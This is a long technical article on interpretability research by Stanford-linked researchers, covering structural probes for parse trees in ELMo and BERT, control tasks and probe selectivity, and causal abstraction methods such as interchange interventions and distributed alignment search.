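# Interpretability research at the Stanford AI Lab: probing and causal abstraction

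## Background: language models, parse trees and the Stanford researchers

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained models process information and why they produce the outputs they do. Since 2019, researchers at Stanford University have studied what the internal states of neural networks represent, and they have developed two methods for doing so. In the first, they train small models called probes to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal states. In the second, called intervention, they change part of the internal state while the network runs and see how the output changes. Most of the experiments concern language models, and the first concerned grammar.

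### From words to vectors

Given some text, a language model assigns each word a probability of coming next or filling a gap. It does this by arithmetic, so it first converts each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe stored only one vector for each word in their vocabulary, so "store" had the same vector in "she went to the store" as in "store the boxes upstairs".

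Newer networks compute contextual representations. Here the function takes in the whole text and returns a vector for each word in it:

f(w₁, …, w_N) = (h₁, …, h_N)

The vector h₇ for the seventh word therefore depends on the other words as well as on the seventh. In models that work strictly from left to right, it depends only on the words up to that point. The network builds these vectors in layers, starting from vectors that carry little more than the identity of each word. Each layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors in the layer below, including those at other positions. A few layers up, the vector at "store" can carry information about the verb, the subject and the rest of the sentence. Researchers call the vector for a given word at a given layer a representation.

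Hewitt and Manning studied two recent networks of this kind, ELMo and BERT, in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019). Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). It combines a network that predicts each word from the words before it with one that predicts each word from the words after it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented Google's BERT model in *BERT* (2018). It learns by filling in hidden words, and every layer uses the text on both sides of a word.

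The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and represents each word as a vector of 1,024 numbers in each layer, so a sentence of eleven words produces about 270,000 numbers, none of them labeled. Examining them one at a time would not help much, because a network can spread a single concept over many numbers and use the same number for several concepts.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's vectors, its weights and the rules for combining them already account for everything it does. But such an account gives a human reader no grasp of the principles at work. They compare networks to the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables affect one another and people look for a few larger variables that simplify the picture. Networks have a big advantage over the weather as an object of study, because researchers can measure every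 variable exactly and set it to any value they like.

### Parse trees and tree distance

Hewitt's blog post about the 2019 paper *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food" to explain why a language model might learn grammar without being taught it. The chef is the one without food, even though the sentence contains the consecutive words "the store was out of food." The text is therefore more likely to continue with the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant than with the chef finding no food at the store and trying another. A model that connects "was" with "chef" has a better chance of predicting the right continuation.

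Linguists write such connections as a dependency parse tree. Every word hangs from another word, called its head, except the root, which is at the top. In the example, the root is "was", "chef" is its subject and hangs from it, "went" hangs from "chef", "to" from "went" and "store" from "to". The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path that joins them. "Chef" is 1 edge from "was", and "store" is 4 edges from "was", although "store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence.

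These are the distances among the five words on that path:

| | was | chef | went | to | store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **was** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **chef** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **went** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **to** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **store** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The tree can be recovered from the table by drawing a line between every two words at distance 1, which gives was–chef, chef–went, went–to and to–store. This works for any sentence, because two words are at distance 1 exactly when an edge joins them. The full sentence has eleven words and so 55 pairs, and the ten pairs at distance 1 are its edges. The table can also be filled in from the tree by counting the edges between each pair of words. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) includes a proposition that sets of tree distances and undirected trees correspond one to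 one.

They add that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree, without their exact values. Words that share an edge are always the closest pairs, so a standard algorithm for finding the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words at the smallest total distance, will pick out the right edges. This is useful in practice because distances between a network's vectors never come out as whole numbers.

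A parse tree is discrete and a network's states are continuous vectors, so it is not obvious what it would mean for the states to contain a tree. Distance can give this idea a meaning because it is defined both between words in a tree and between vectors. Researchers can check whether words that are close in the tree are also close, in some suitable sense, in the network's vector space.

Distances leave out the direction of each edge. For example, "chef" and "was" are 1 apart whichever of them is the head. Depth, the number of edges between a word and the root, supplies the direction, because the deeper of two connected words depends on the other. Here "was" has depth 0, "chef" 1 and "store" 4. Linguists disagree about which word is the head in some phrases, such as "to the store", and Hewitt and Manning see partly avoiding those disputes as an advantage of using distances.

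### Behaving, reading and using

People easily confuse three questions about a network and a property such as "chef is the subject of was": whether the network's behavior is consistent with the property, whether a researcher can read the property from the network's states, and whether the network uses the property to produce its output.

Behaviour is the easiest to test, because researchers need only the network's inputs and outputs. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues checked whether language models give a higher probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject than to the form that agrees with another nearby noun. The two nouns need to differ in number. In the chef sentence both are singular, so a network that simply matched the verb to the nearest noun would also prefer "was" to "were". If "stores" replaced "store", that rule would give the wrong answer. According to *Finding Syntax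 with Structural Probes*, the strength of such tests is that researchers need no theory of how the network does the task. However, researchers also learn little from them about how the network does it.

Researchers train a probe to find out what they can read from the states. They take sentences that people have annotated with the property, run the network on them without changing its weights, and record the vector for each word. Then they train a small model to predict the annotation from the vector, and test it on sentences it wasn't trained on. If it does well, the vectors contain the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract. But Hewitt acknowledges in his post that the probe answers only a stand-in for the original question.

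Hall Maudslay and colleagues found little agreement on what separates a probe from an ordinary model for the task. They see the researcher's purpose as the main difference, since a probe should reveal what is already in the network without doing much to extract it. In *Analysis methods in NLP*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, Potts warns that a very powerful probe may lead researchers to find things that are in the probe rather than the network. Researchers can check for this with control tasks, which Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019.

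Many researchers keep their probes weak by allowing them only a linear map. A linear map multiplies a vector h by a matrix B, so each number in the result Bh is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. For example, a linear map could turn the three numbers (a, b, c) into the two numbers (a + b, 2c). Such a map can rotate, stretch or flatten a space, and flattening can discard information irrelevant to the property being probed. It cannot bend the space, which limits how complicated a computation it can perform. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe looks for a linear map under which squared distances between word vectors match tree distances.

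A probe can read a property from a network's states even if the network doesn't use it. If a vector identifies the word "store", a good enough probe can determine from it that the word has five letters, whether or not the number of letters affects the network's predictions. Stanford's *Probes*, a lecture from a 2026 course, illustrates a related trap with the example of students taking a final exam. Students who pass tend to have handed in more assignments and to have higher grades, and the two are correlated. A classifier that separates those who pass from those who fail may still point towards higher grades and *fewer* assignments, because that direction divides the two groups best. The direction is fine for sorting students, but it would be terrible advice for a student.

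What a network uses is a causal question, and a causal model can express a possible answer. The model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from those of other variables. Geiger uses the addition of two-digit numbers as an example in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The inputs are the four digits. One intermediate variable is the carry, which is 1 if the last digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer comes from the two last digits, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the two first digits and the carry. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.

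An intervention replaces the rule for a variable with a fixed value and leaves every other rule unchanged. Setting the carry to 0 while keeping the inputs at 17 and 25 changes the model's output from 42 to 32. This shows what the carry does in this algorithm more directly than observing correct sums would.

A neural network is also a causal model. Its variables are the numbers in its vectors, and its rules are the arithmetic that computes each layer from the one before. If a network adds numbers using a carry, some part of its state should act as the carry, and changing that part should turn 42 into 32. An interchange intervention makes this change by replacing that part with the same part from a run on another input, such as 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. In a short talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) predicted that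 probes, which give weaker evidence than interventions, would not identify the mechanisms that researchers are after.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the algorithms a trained network carries out internally. It differs from behavioural interpretability, which explains a model through its inputs and outputs. Geiger and colleagues treat causal analysis as the core of mechanistic interpretability.

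### The researchers and the AI Lab

John Hewitt did the work on probes as a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, advised by Christopher Manning and Percy Liang. Manning, who works in both linguistics and computer science, started the Stanford NLP Group in 2000, and Liang, a computer scientist, joined it in 2012. The work on causal abstraction came mostly from other parts of the university. Atticus Geiger was a doctoral student in linguistics, Christopher Potts is a linguist, and Thomas Icard works on logic and philosophy.

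These researchers have different ties to the Stanford AI Lab. The lab's faculty page lists Liang and Manning as faculty and Icard and Potts as affiliated faculty. Hewitt and Geiger are not listed because the page does not cover doctoral students. The label "Stanford AI Lab" therefore fits the professors behind this research but describes the research as a whole only loosely. The 2025 paper on causal abstraction has eleven authors, four of whom, including Geiger, gave an affiliation outside Stanford.

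That affiliation was the Pr(Ai)²R Group, short for Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research. According to Geiger's CV, the group is remote and non-profit, and Geiger started working there in October 2023, two months before finishing the doctorate. Geiger has since moved to Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research, but has kept a link to Stanford. In spring 2026, Geiger and Icard were among the instructors of a new Stanford course on interpretability, which drew more than 200 applications. Hewitt is now an assistant professor at Columbia University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

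## Evidence from probes: parse trees and control tasks

### The structural probe

The structural probe consists of a single matrix B. For any two words in a sentence, Hewitt and Manning take the difference between their vectors, multiply it by B and square the length of the result:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

They use the same B for every pair of words in every sentence, and train it so that this squared distance comes as close as possible to the tree distance d_T. In full, they look for the B that minimizes

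Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences and |s| is the number of words in s. If two words are 4 edges apart and their squared distance under B is 3.2, the pair adds 0.8 to the error. A sentence of n words has n² pairs, so dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences from dominating the training.

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice. Coenen and colleagues later found a geometric reason, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues mention. Suppose each edge of the tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. In the chef sentence, "was" could sit at (0, 0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0, 0), "went" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "to" at (1, 1, 1, 0) and "store" at (1, 1, 1, 1). The squared distance from "was" to "store" is then 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is their tree distance, and the squared distances between the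 other pairs match too. Unsquared distances can't match every tree. If a head has three dependents, each is 1 edge from the head and 2 edges from the other dependents, so the head would have to lie exactly halfway between every two of them, which is impossible with three separate points.

To extract a tree from the trained probe, Hewitt and Manning compute the squared distances between words in a new sentence and take the minimum spanning tree. They measure what share of the annotators' edges it recovers, ignoring direction, and how well the predicted distances rank the words from near to far. They also train a second probe, with its own matrix, so that ‖Bh_i‖² matches the depth of word i. The word with the smallest value is the predicted root.

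They ran both probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with parse annotations:

| Vectors | Correct edges | Distance correlation | Correct root |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (left-to-right chain) | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo layer 0, averaged over nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| Untrained contextualizer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
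| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 | 88.0% |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The first four rows are baselines, which are needed to interpret the other scores. A chain that joins each word to the next requires no network, yet it gets almost half of the edges right because so many English words depend on a neighbor. The untrained contextualizer is a network layer of the same size as ELMo's that receives ELMo's word vectors but has random weights, so it mixes information from surrounding words without having learned how. The probe gets 59.8% from it, mostly with trees that differ from a chain in simple ways. Training therefore accounts for the 17 points between this baseline and ELMo layer 1. BERT-large scores 23 points above the baseline, but it also has a different architecture, so training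 may not explain the whole gap.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the rank of B, the number of dimensions that remain after the linear map. Raising the rank above 64 or 128 brought no gain, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, so the information about trees seems to take up a small part of the space. All three networks needed about the same rank, which Hewitt and Manning called curious but did not explain.

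### Testing the claim

Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network used as a probe to parse better than theirs. Hall Maudslay and colleagues showed that a probe of the same size can too. They kept the matrix B and changed only the training objective, which turned the probe into an ordinary parser. At each training step, the parser builds the minimum spanning tree from its current distances and compares the tree's total length with that of the correct tree. The error is zero when the two trees match. On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more edges than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, including English, where it was ahead by 11.1 points.

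The structural probe ranked distances better in all nine languages. A parser only has to learn which pairs are near and which are far, whereas the probe has to get the whole order right. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed distances from each method's finished trees, the average difference in correlation fell to 0.0006. The 82.5% figure is a poor measure of how much syntax BERT has, because it depends on what the probe's designers chose to optimize. These results don't count against the presence of trees in BERT's vectors, since the parser found more of them than the probe did.

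A linear probe can also miss some of the syntax a model encodes. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (White, Pimentel and colleagues, 2021) replaced the squared distance with 2 − 2·exp(−‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²/2σ²), which makes the probe non-linear without adding trainable parameters. The share of correct edges rose in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and by 8.4 points in Tamil. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. However, the new distance levels off at 2, so pairs that are far apart all get nearly the same value. They acknowledge that this focus on close pairs may explain part of the gain, and their probe had the best distance correlation in only two of the languages.

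In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) trained structural probes on 11 languages and recovered 76.8% of parse-tree edges on average, 22 points above the better baseline for each language. Probes trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh still recovered 70.4% on average, although results varied a lot. In Chinese, such a probe recovered 51.3% of edges, compared with 66.3% for a probe trained on Chinese. A probe that had only memorized facts about particular words should do badly on a language it wasn't trained on. Word order doesn't explain the transfer either. Probes trained on languages that put nearly all adjectives before the noun linked French adjectives to their nouns about equally well in either position.

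Chi and colleagues also looked at the vector from each dependent to its head, B(h_head − h_dependent). These vectors formed clusters that largely matched linguists' categories, such as subject and object, even though the probe was never given those labels. Some clusters differed from those categories. According to *finding crosslingual syntax*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the study, adjectives that come before the noun formed a separate cluster from those that come after it, and indirect objects clustered with direct ones.

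The polar probe turns this observation into a training goal. A distance is the same in both directions, so the structural probe can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat". Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, trained a linear map to make difference vectors point the same way for relations of the same type and at right angles for different types. With it they recovered 70.2% of edges with the correct type and direction from BERT-large, 60.6% from Mistral-7B and 62.9% from Llama-2-7B. On a randomly initialized model, the map told relation types apart no better than chance. The polar probe was no better than the structural probe at finding the edges themselves.

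Probes can also show in which layers the parts of a parse tree appear. *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the structural probe to each layer of BERT and finds that small phrases, such as the subject with its article, appear in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its dependents.

All these probes were trained on ordinary text, where the meanings of words reveal much of the grammar. For example, a probe can use the meanings of "chef" and "food" to connect them to a nearby verb. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed such hints by replacing many words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", while keeping the trees the same. With the parser-style probe, the share of correct edges fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although BERT was still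 20.4 points above a baseline of context-free word vectors. The structural probe did worse. BERT's lead in distance correlation over a baseline that ignores the words shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell slightly below a simple chain.

The result is best read as a reason to be cautious about the probes' scores, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude from it that BERT lacks syntax. They trained the probes on normal sentences, so the probes may have learned to rely on meaning even if BERT's vectors also represent grammar separately from meaning.

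*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) later tested which features of a sentence mislead the probes, using the same three models as for the polar probe and 80,000 generated sentences that vary one feature at a time. Word distance mattered most. When adverbs separated subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of only three words lowered accuracy on that edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depth mattered too, and at depth 10 in ordinary text the probes did about as well as the raw vectors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". The chef sentence could cause a similar error because "store" stands next to "was".

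The predictability of the words made little difference to the probes' accuracy, so Diego-Simón and colleagues expected probes to handle nonsense better than long or deep sentences. This finding is compatible with the Jabberwocky result, because unexpected words are still real words that the model saw in training. The probes also remained far more accurate overall than a chain or the raw vectors. The researchers suggest that one possible cause of the errors is the probes' training data, in which most edges join adjacent words. They leave open whether the models themselves sometimes get the structure wrong.

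### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes can also succeed by memorizing words. "The" is always an article and "went" is always a verb, so a probe that can recognize words from their vectors could learn each word's part of speech. It would score well even if the network had learned nothing about grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorize.

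The Penn Treebank has 45 part-of-speech tags. Hewitt and Liang assign one at random to each distinct word in the vocabulary, drawing common tags more often so that the overall mix resembles the real one. "Store" might get the tag for adverbs, which it then keeps in every sentence, whether it is used as a noun or a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and recall its tag. They use a similar control for dependency edges, in which each distinct word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

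Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for tagging with ELMo layer 1:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
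| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The accuracy of the linear probe and the larger probe with a hidden layer differs by only 0.1 points on the real tags, but by more than 21 points on the random tags. The larger probe can memorize almost the whole list of random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Dropout, which sets some of the numbers to zero at random during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It stops a model from fitting quirks of the training sentences that don't recur elsewhere. But a memorized list of words carries over to new sentences, because the same words appear there with the same tags, so dropout does little to prevent memorization. A hidden layer of 10 units instead forces all the information through ten numbers. That is evidently enough for real parts of speech, which ELMo's vectors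 already separate well, but it leaves much less room for thousands of unrelated word–tag pairs. Training on fewer sentences also made the tagging probes more selective, presumably because a rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list.

Dependency edges were harder. The simplest probe for them is bilinear, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through one matrix. Here dropout helped, raising the bilinear probe's selectivity from 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 to 90.4 − 73.7 = 16.7. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 on the real edges and 93.0 on the random ones, for a selectivity of −0.7. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for selectivity, one with two hidden layers was more accurate than the bilinear probe, at 92.8 against 91.0. They infer that a bilinear function misses some of the syntactic information, which fits what White and colleagues later found.

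The less selective probes also introduced errors. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often mistagged the word ending in -s as a plural proper noun, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected "proper noun" and "plural" separately and combined them itself. If so, its tags included a distinction that was not present in ELMo's representations.

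Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. Several earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. With the linear probe, layer 1 has higher accuracy than layer 2 (97.2 versus 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Layer 1 is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and use its identity to predict the tag. An untrained network has an accuracy of 96.3, almost as high as layer 2's, so accuracy alone would suggest that layer 2 had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the untrained network's selectivity is only 20.6, well below layer 2's.

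Control tasks of this kind don't apply to the structural probe because, as White and colleagues point out, they assign labels to word types, whereas a parse tree describes a whole sentence. Comparison with an untrained network and transfer between languages are still the main checks against attributing to the network what the probe itself learned.

### How complex may a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang's results favor simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. They take the aim of probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the amount by which knowing a representation R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

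I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Any probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, is at least H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, and deliberately weakening the probe makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is "no difference" between a probe that learns the task and one that reveals linguistic structure.

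The argument is sound for that quantity, but the quantity is of limited use. A network computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about the parse than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing may, in a sense, not be well grounded. Hewitt and Liang had started from a similar observation, that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves its input. Researchers usually want to know how easily a probe can extract the information, so they need some way to account for how much the probe itself has to learn.

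Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, build that effort into the score. They measure the length of the shortest message that would convey all the correct labels to someone who already has the representations. The message can be short if the labels follow a simple pattern in the vectors, but if the labels are random, it must contain something close to the whole list of words and tags. Its length therefore reflects both how well a probe can predict the labels and how much effort the prediction takes. Voita and Titov found this measure more stable than ordinary probe accuracy, and it removes the need to search manually for the right settings. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) defends the use of controls. It recommends them over cross-entropy alone for choosing a probe, and shows that randomizing the labels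 is equivalent to randomizing the representations.

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) raises a different objection, disputing the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. It gave random tags to words and probed GPT-2, first as trained and then with all its weights reset at random. The reset lowered the accuracy of a probe with hidden layers from 69.6% to 45.7%, and that of a linear probe from 48.8% to 35.8%, so the trained representations had been helping with the random task, probably by making words easier to identify.

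This weakens selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. Li and colleagues' own method, which trains a prefix that prompts GPT-2 to answer questions about grammar, had the lowest selectivity of the three on the trained model. But it also learned the least from the randomized model, which suggests that it adds little knowledge of its own. The objection doesn't affect the comparison of ELMo's layers, because that comparison is already based on the assumption that words are easier to identify in some representations than in others. In general, though, selectivity can be low either because the probe is good at memorizing or because words remain easy to identify in the network's representations.

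Researchers have since adapted the idea to properties other than grammar. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copy a single internal state from a run where a language model reasons step by step before answering into a run where it must answer the same question at once, and record whether the answer is now correct. They then train a linear probe to predict this outcome from the state. On Llama 3.1 8B, across 25 tasks, the probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

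The probe's accuracy might only reflect how far along in the reasoning a state was, since earlier states succeed more often. Assigning random tags to words would not test for this, so Mehrafarin and Konstas designed controls based on position. In one, they shuffle the real outcomes among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and outcomes. A probe trained on the shuffled outcomes reaches only 55%, which gives a selectivity of about 28 points. A stricter control gives each position one fixed random label, and the selectivity is 22 points. The probe for a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fails on a task about judging causes, where it reaches 52% and does slightly worse than the stricter control.

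## Evidence from interventions: swapping internal states between inputs

A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the property, so researchers also intervene on the network's internal state. Geiger, Lu and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They express a hypothesis about how the network works as a causal model, then match each variable in the model to a place in the network that might hold its value. They test the match with interchange interventions, which replace the state at that place with the state from another input, and check whether the swap has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the causal model.

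### A network that adds three numbers

Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. To test this, researchers guess that some location L in the network holds S.

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), then S in the causal model is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Setting S to 9 while the model processes the base changes its output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The researchers then copy the network's state at L from the source run into the base run. If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network must output 12. If L held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the total, the output would be 15. One match could be luck, so the full claim requires a match on every pair. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs.

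Geiger and colleagues also constructed a network for which probing would be misleading. Given i, j and k, its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network outputs the value of the middle unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit leaves the output at 6 because its output weight is zero. Swapping the middle unit gives 15. None of the swaps gives 12, so no unit plays the role of S, even though a probe could read i + j and k from separate units. A control task wouldn't expose the problem, because the probe hasn't memorized anything and correctly identifies what the unit contains.

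### Sentences with several quantifiers

The main experiment used MQNLI, a dataset of artificial sentence pairs full of words like "every", "some" and "no". The task is to label the first sentence as entailing the second, contradicting it, or neither (neutral). The labels come from an algorithm that works up a tree, comparing corresponding words, then corresponding phrases, then whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues used the hardest version, whose training set has just enough examples for a simple symbolic model to solve the test set. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy, while a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, reached 46.3%. Much of BERT's advantage came from its earlier training on ordinary text; without that training, it scored about 49.1%.

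To find out whether BERT succeeded because it had learned something like the tree, the researchers tested one intermediate variable at a time, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. For example, in the base pair, "every baker eats some stale bread" entails "every baker eats some bread", because stale bread is bread. The source pair has "bread" in the first sentence and "stale bread" in the second. If the algorithm processes the base pair with the source pair's noun-phrase relation, its answer changes from entailment to neutral. If BERT stores and uses the relation at some location, replacing the base pair's state there with the source pair's should change BERT's answer in the same way.

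They sampled 1,000 examples and swapped internal states for all one million ordered pairs at each of dozens of candidate locations. They didn't expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer the algorithm predicted. Within such a set, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. At least one swap in the set also had to change the algorithm's answer, because otherwise a network that ignored the swapped state could pass.

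For the object noun phrases, BERT's largest set had 383 examples, with the relation located in layer 4 above the adjective in the first sentence's object. The BiLSTM's largest set for that variable had 7 examples. For the other twelve variables, BERT's sets ranged from 55 to 214 examples, and the BiLSTM's never exceeded 25.

This is good evidence that BERT computes the noun-phrase relation and uses it some of the time. But the set leaves out more than 600 of the examples, and because the researchers chose it by its results, it doesn't predict which sentences BERT will handle this way. The exact variable is also uncertain. Geiger and colleagues tried variants of the hypothesis with a word added or removed. All of them did worse, but one that also included the first sentence's subject noun reached 372.

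They then trained probes for the same relation on 12,800 examples. The probes found it at nearly every location tested, and measuring selectivity instead of accuracy didn't change the pattern. Swaps, however, worked at only a few locations. BERT's layers pass information between positions, so the relation is presumably readable in many places that later layers don't use for the answer. Probes can still save work by suggesting where to intervene, and the researchers describe using them this way in the Stanford AI Lab blog post *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*.

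The structure in BERT was hardly spontaneous, because the training data included labels for the matching phrases as well as for whole sentences. BERT was therefore trained to compare "stale bread" with "bread" directly. But the training didn't specify where to store the relation or require BERT to reuse it when labeling a whole sentence, and the BiLSTM developed little structure from the same labels. The experiment shows that a pretrained network can assemble steps it has been taught into something like the intended algorithm, but not that BERT would have learned those steps from whole sentences alone.

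### Interchange intervention accuracy

Later studies mostly use a simpler measure than the largest agreeing set. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (number of base–source pairs where the two outputs match) / (number of pairs tested)

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a tiny network that computes "and". Its two inputs are 0 or 1, and its hidden units are

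h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it gets every input right. The hypothesis is that h₁ stands for the first input and h₂ for the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), copying h₁ from the source should make the first input count as true. The second is already true, so the algorithm predicts "true". But the network's sum is now 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it answers "false". With 16 ordered pairs and two variables, there are 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so IIA is 81.25%.

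Researchers can also train a network to pass this test by using the algorithm's prediction after a swap as the correct answer. When Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT on the quantifier task, both its accuracy and its IIA came close to 100%, as long as they placed the variable in layer 6 or later. They trained another BERT on extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences. It also answered perfectly, but its IIA was very low, which means that only the first network had the intended structure at the location tested.

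### Distributed alignment search

To swap neurons, researchers have to search through a huge number of possible alignments and assume that each variable has its own neurons, which may not be true.

Suppose a network stores a variable as the sum of two neurons. Their values are (1, 3) on the base input and (5, 1) on the source input, so the variable is 4 on the base and 6 on the source. A correct swap should bring the sum to 6. Copying only the first neuron gives (5, 3), which sums to 8, and copying only the second gives (1, 1), which sums to 2. Copying both gives 6, but it also overwrites the difference between the neurons, which the network may use for something else. Taking the sum from the source and keeping the difference of −2 from the base avoids this and gives (2, 4).

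In distributed alignment search (DAS), a computer learns which combinations of neurons to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, rotate the state, replace some of its coordinates with those from the source, and rotate the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]

R is the rotation matrix used as the alignment map. The list m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep, and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the two-neuron example, R is a 45-degree rotation, so one new coordinate is the sum of the two neurons' values and the other is their difference, each divided by √2.

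Gradient descent adjusts R to bring the network's outputs after the swaps as close as possible to the algorithm's predictions, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Limiting the alignment map to rotations matters because an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) keeps its map linear for this reason, and counts only how much the learned directions outperform its controls.

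The first test was a task about equality. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. A small network learned the task perfectly, and the researchers compared three hypotheses about its intermediate variables. These are the IIA scores in the network's first layer, where guessing would give about 0.50:

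| Hypothesized variables | DAS | Best group of neurons found by search | Neurons closest to the DAS result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Without the rotation, the researchers would have rejected the correct hypothesis. The DAS scores are somewhat inflated, since each is the best of several settings and three runs, measured on the same data used to learn the rotation. But the researchers used the same procedure to look for the first object's identity and found nothing.

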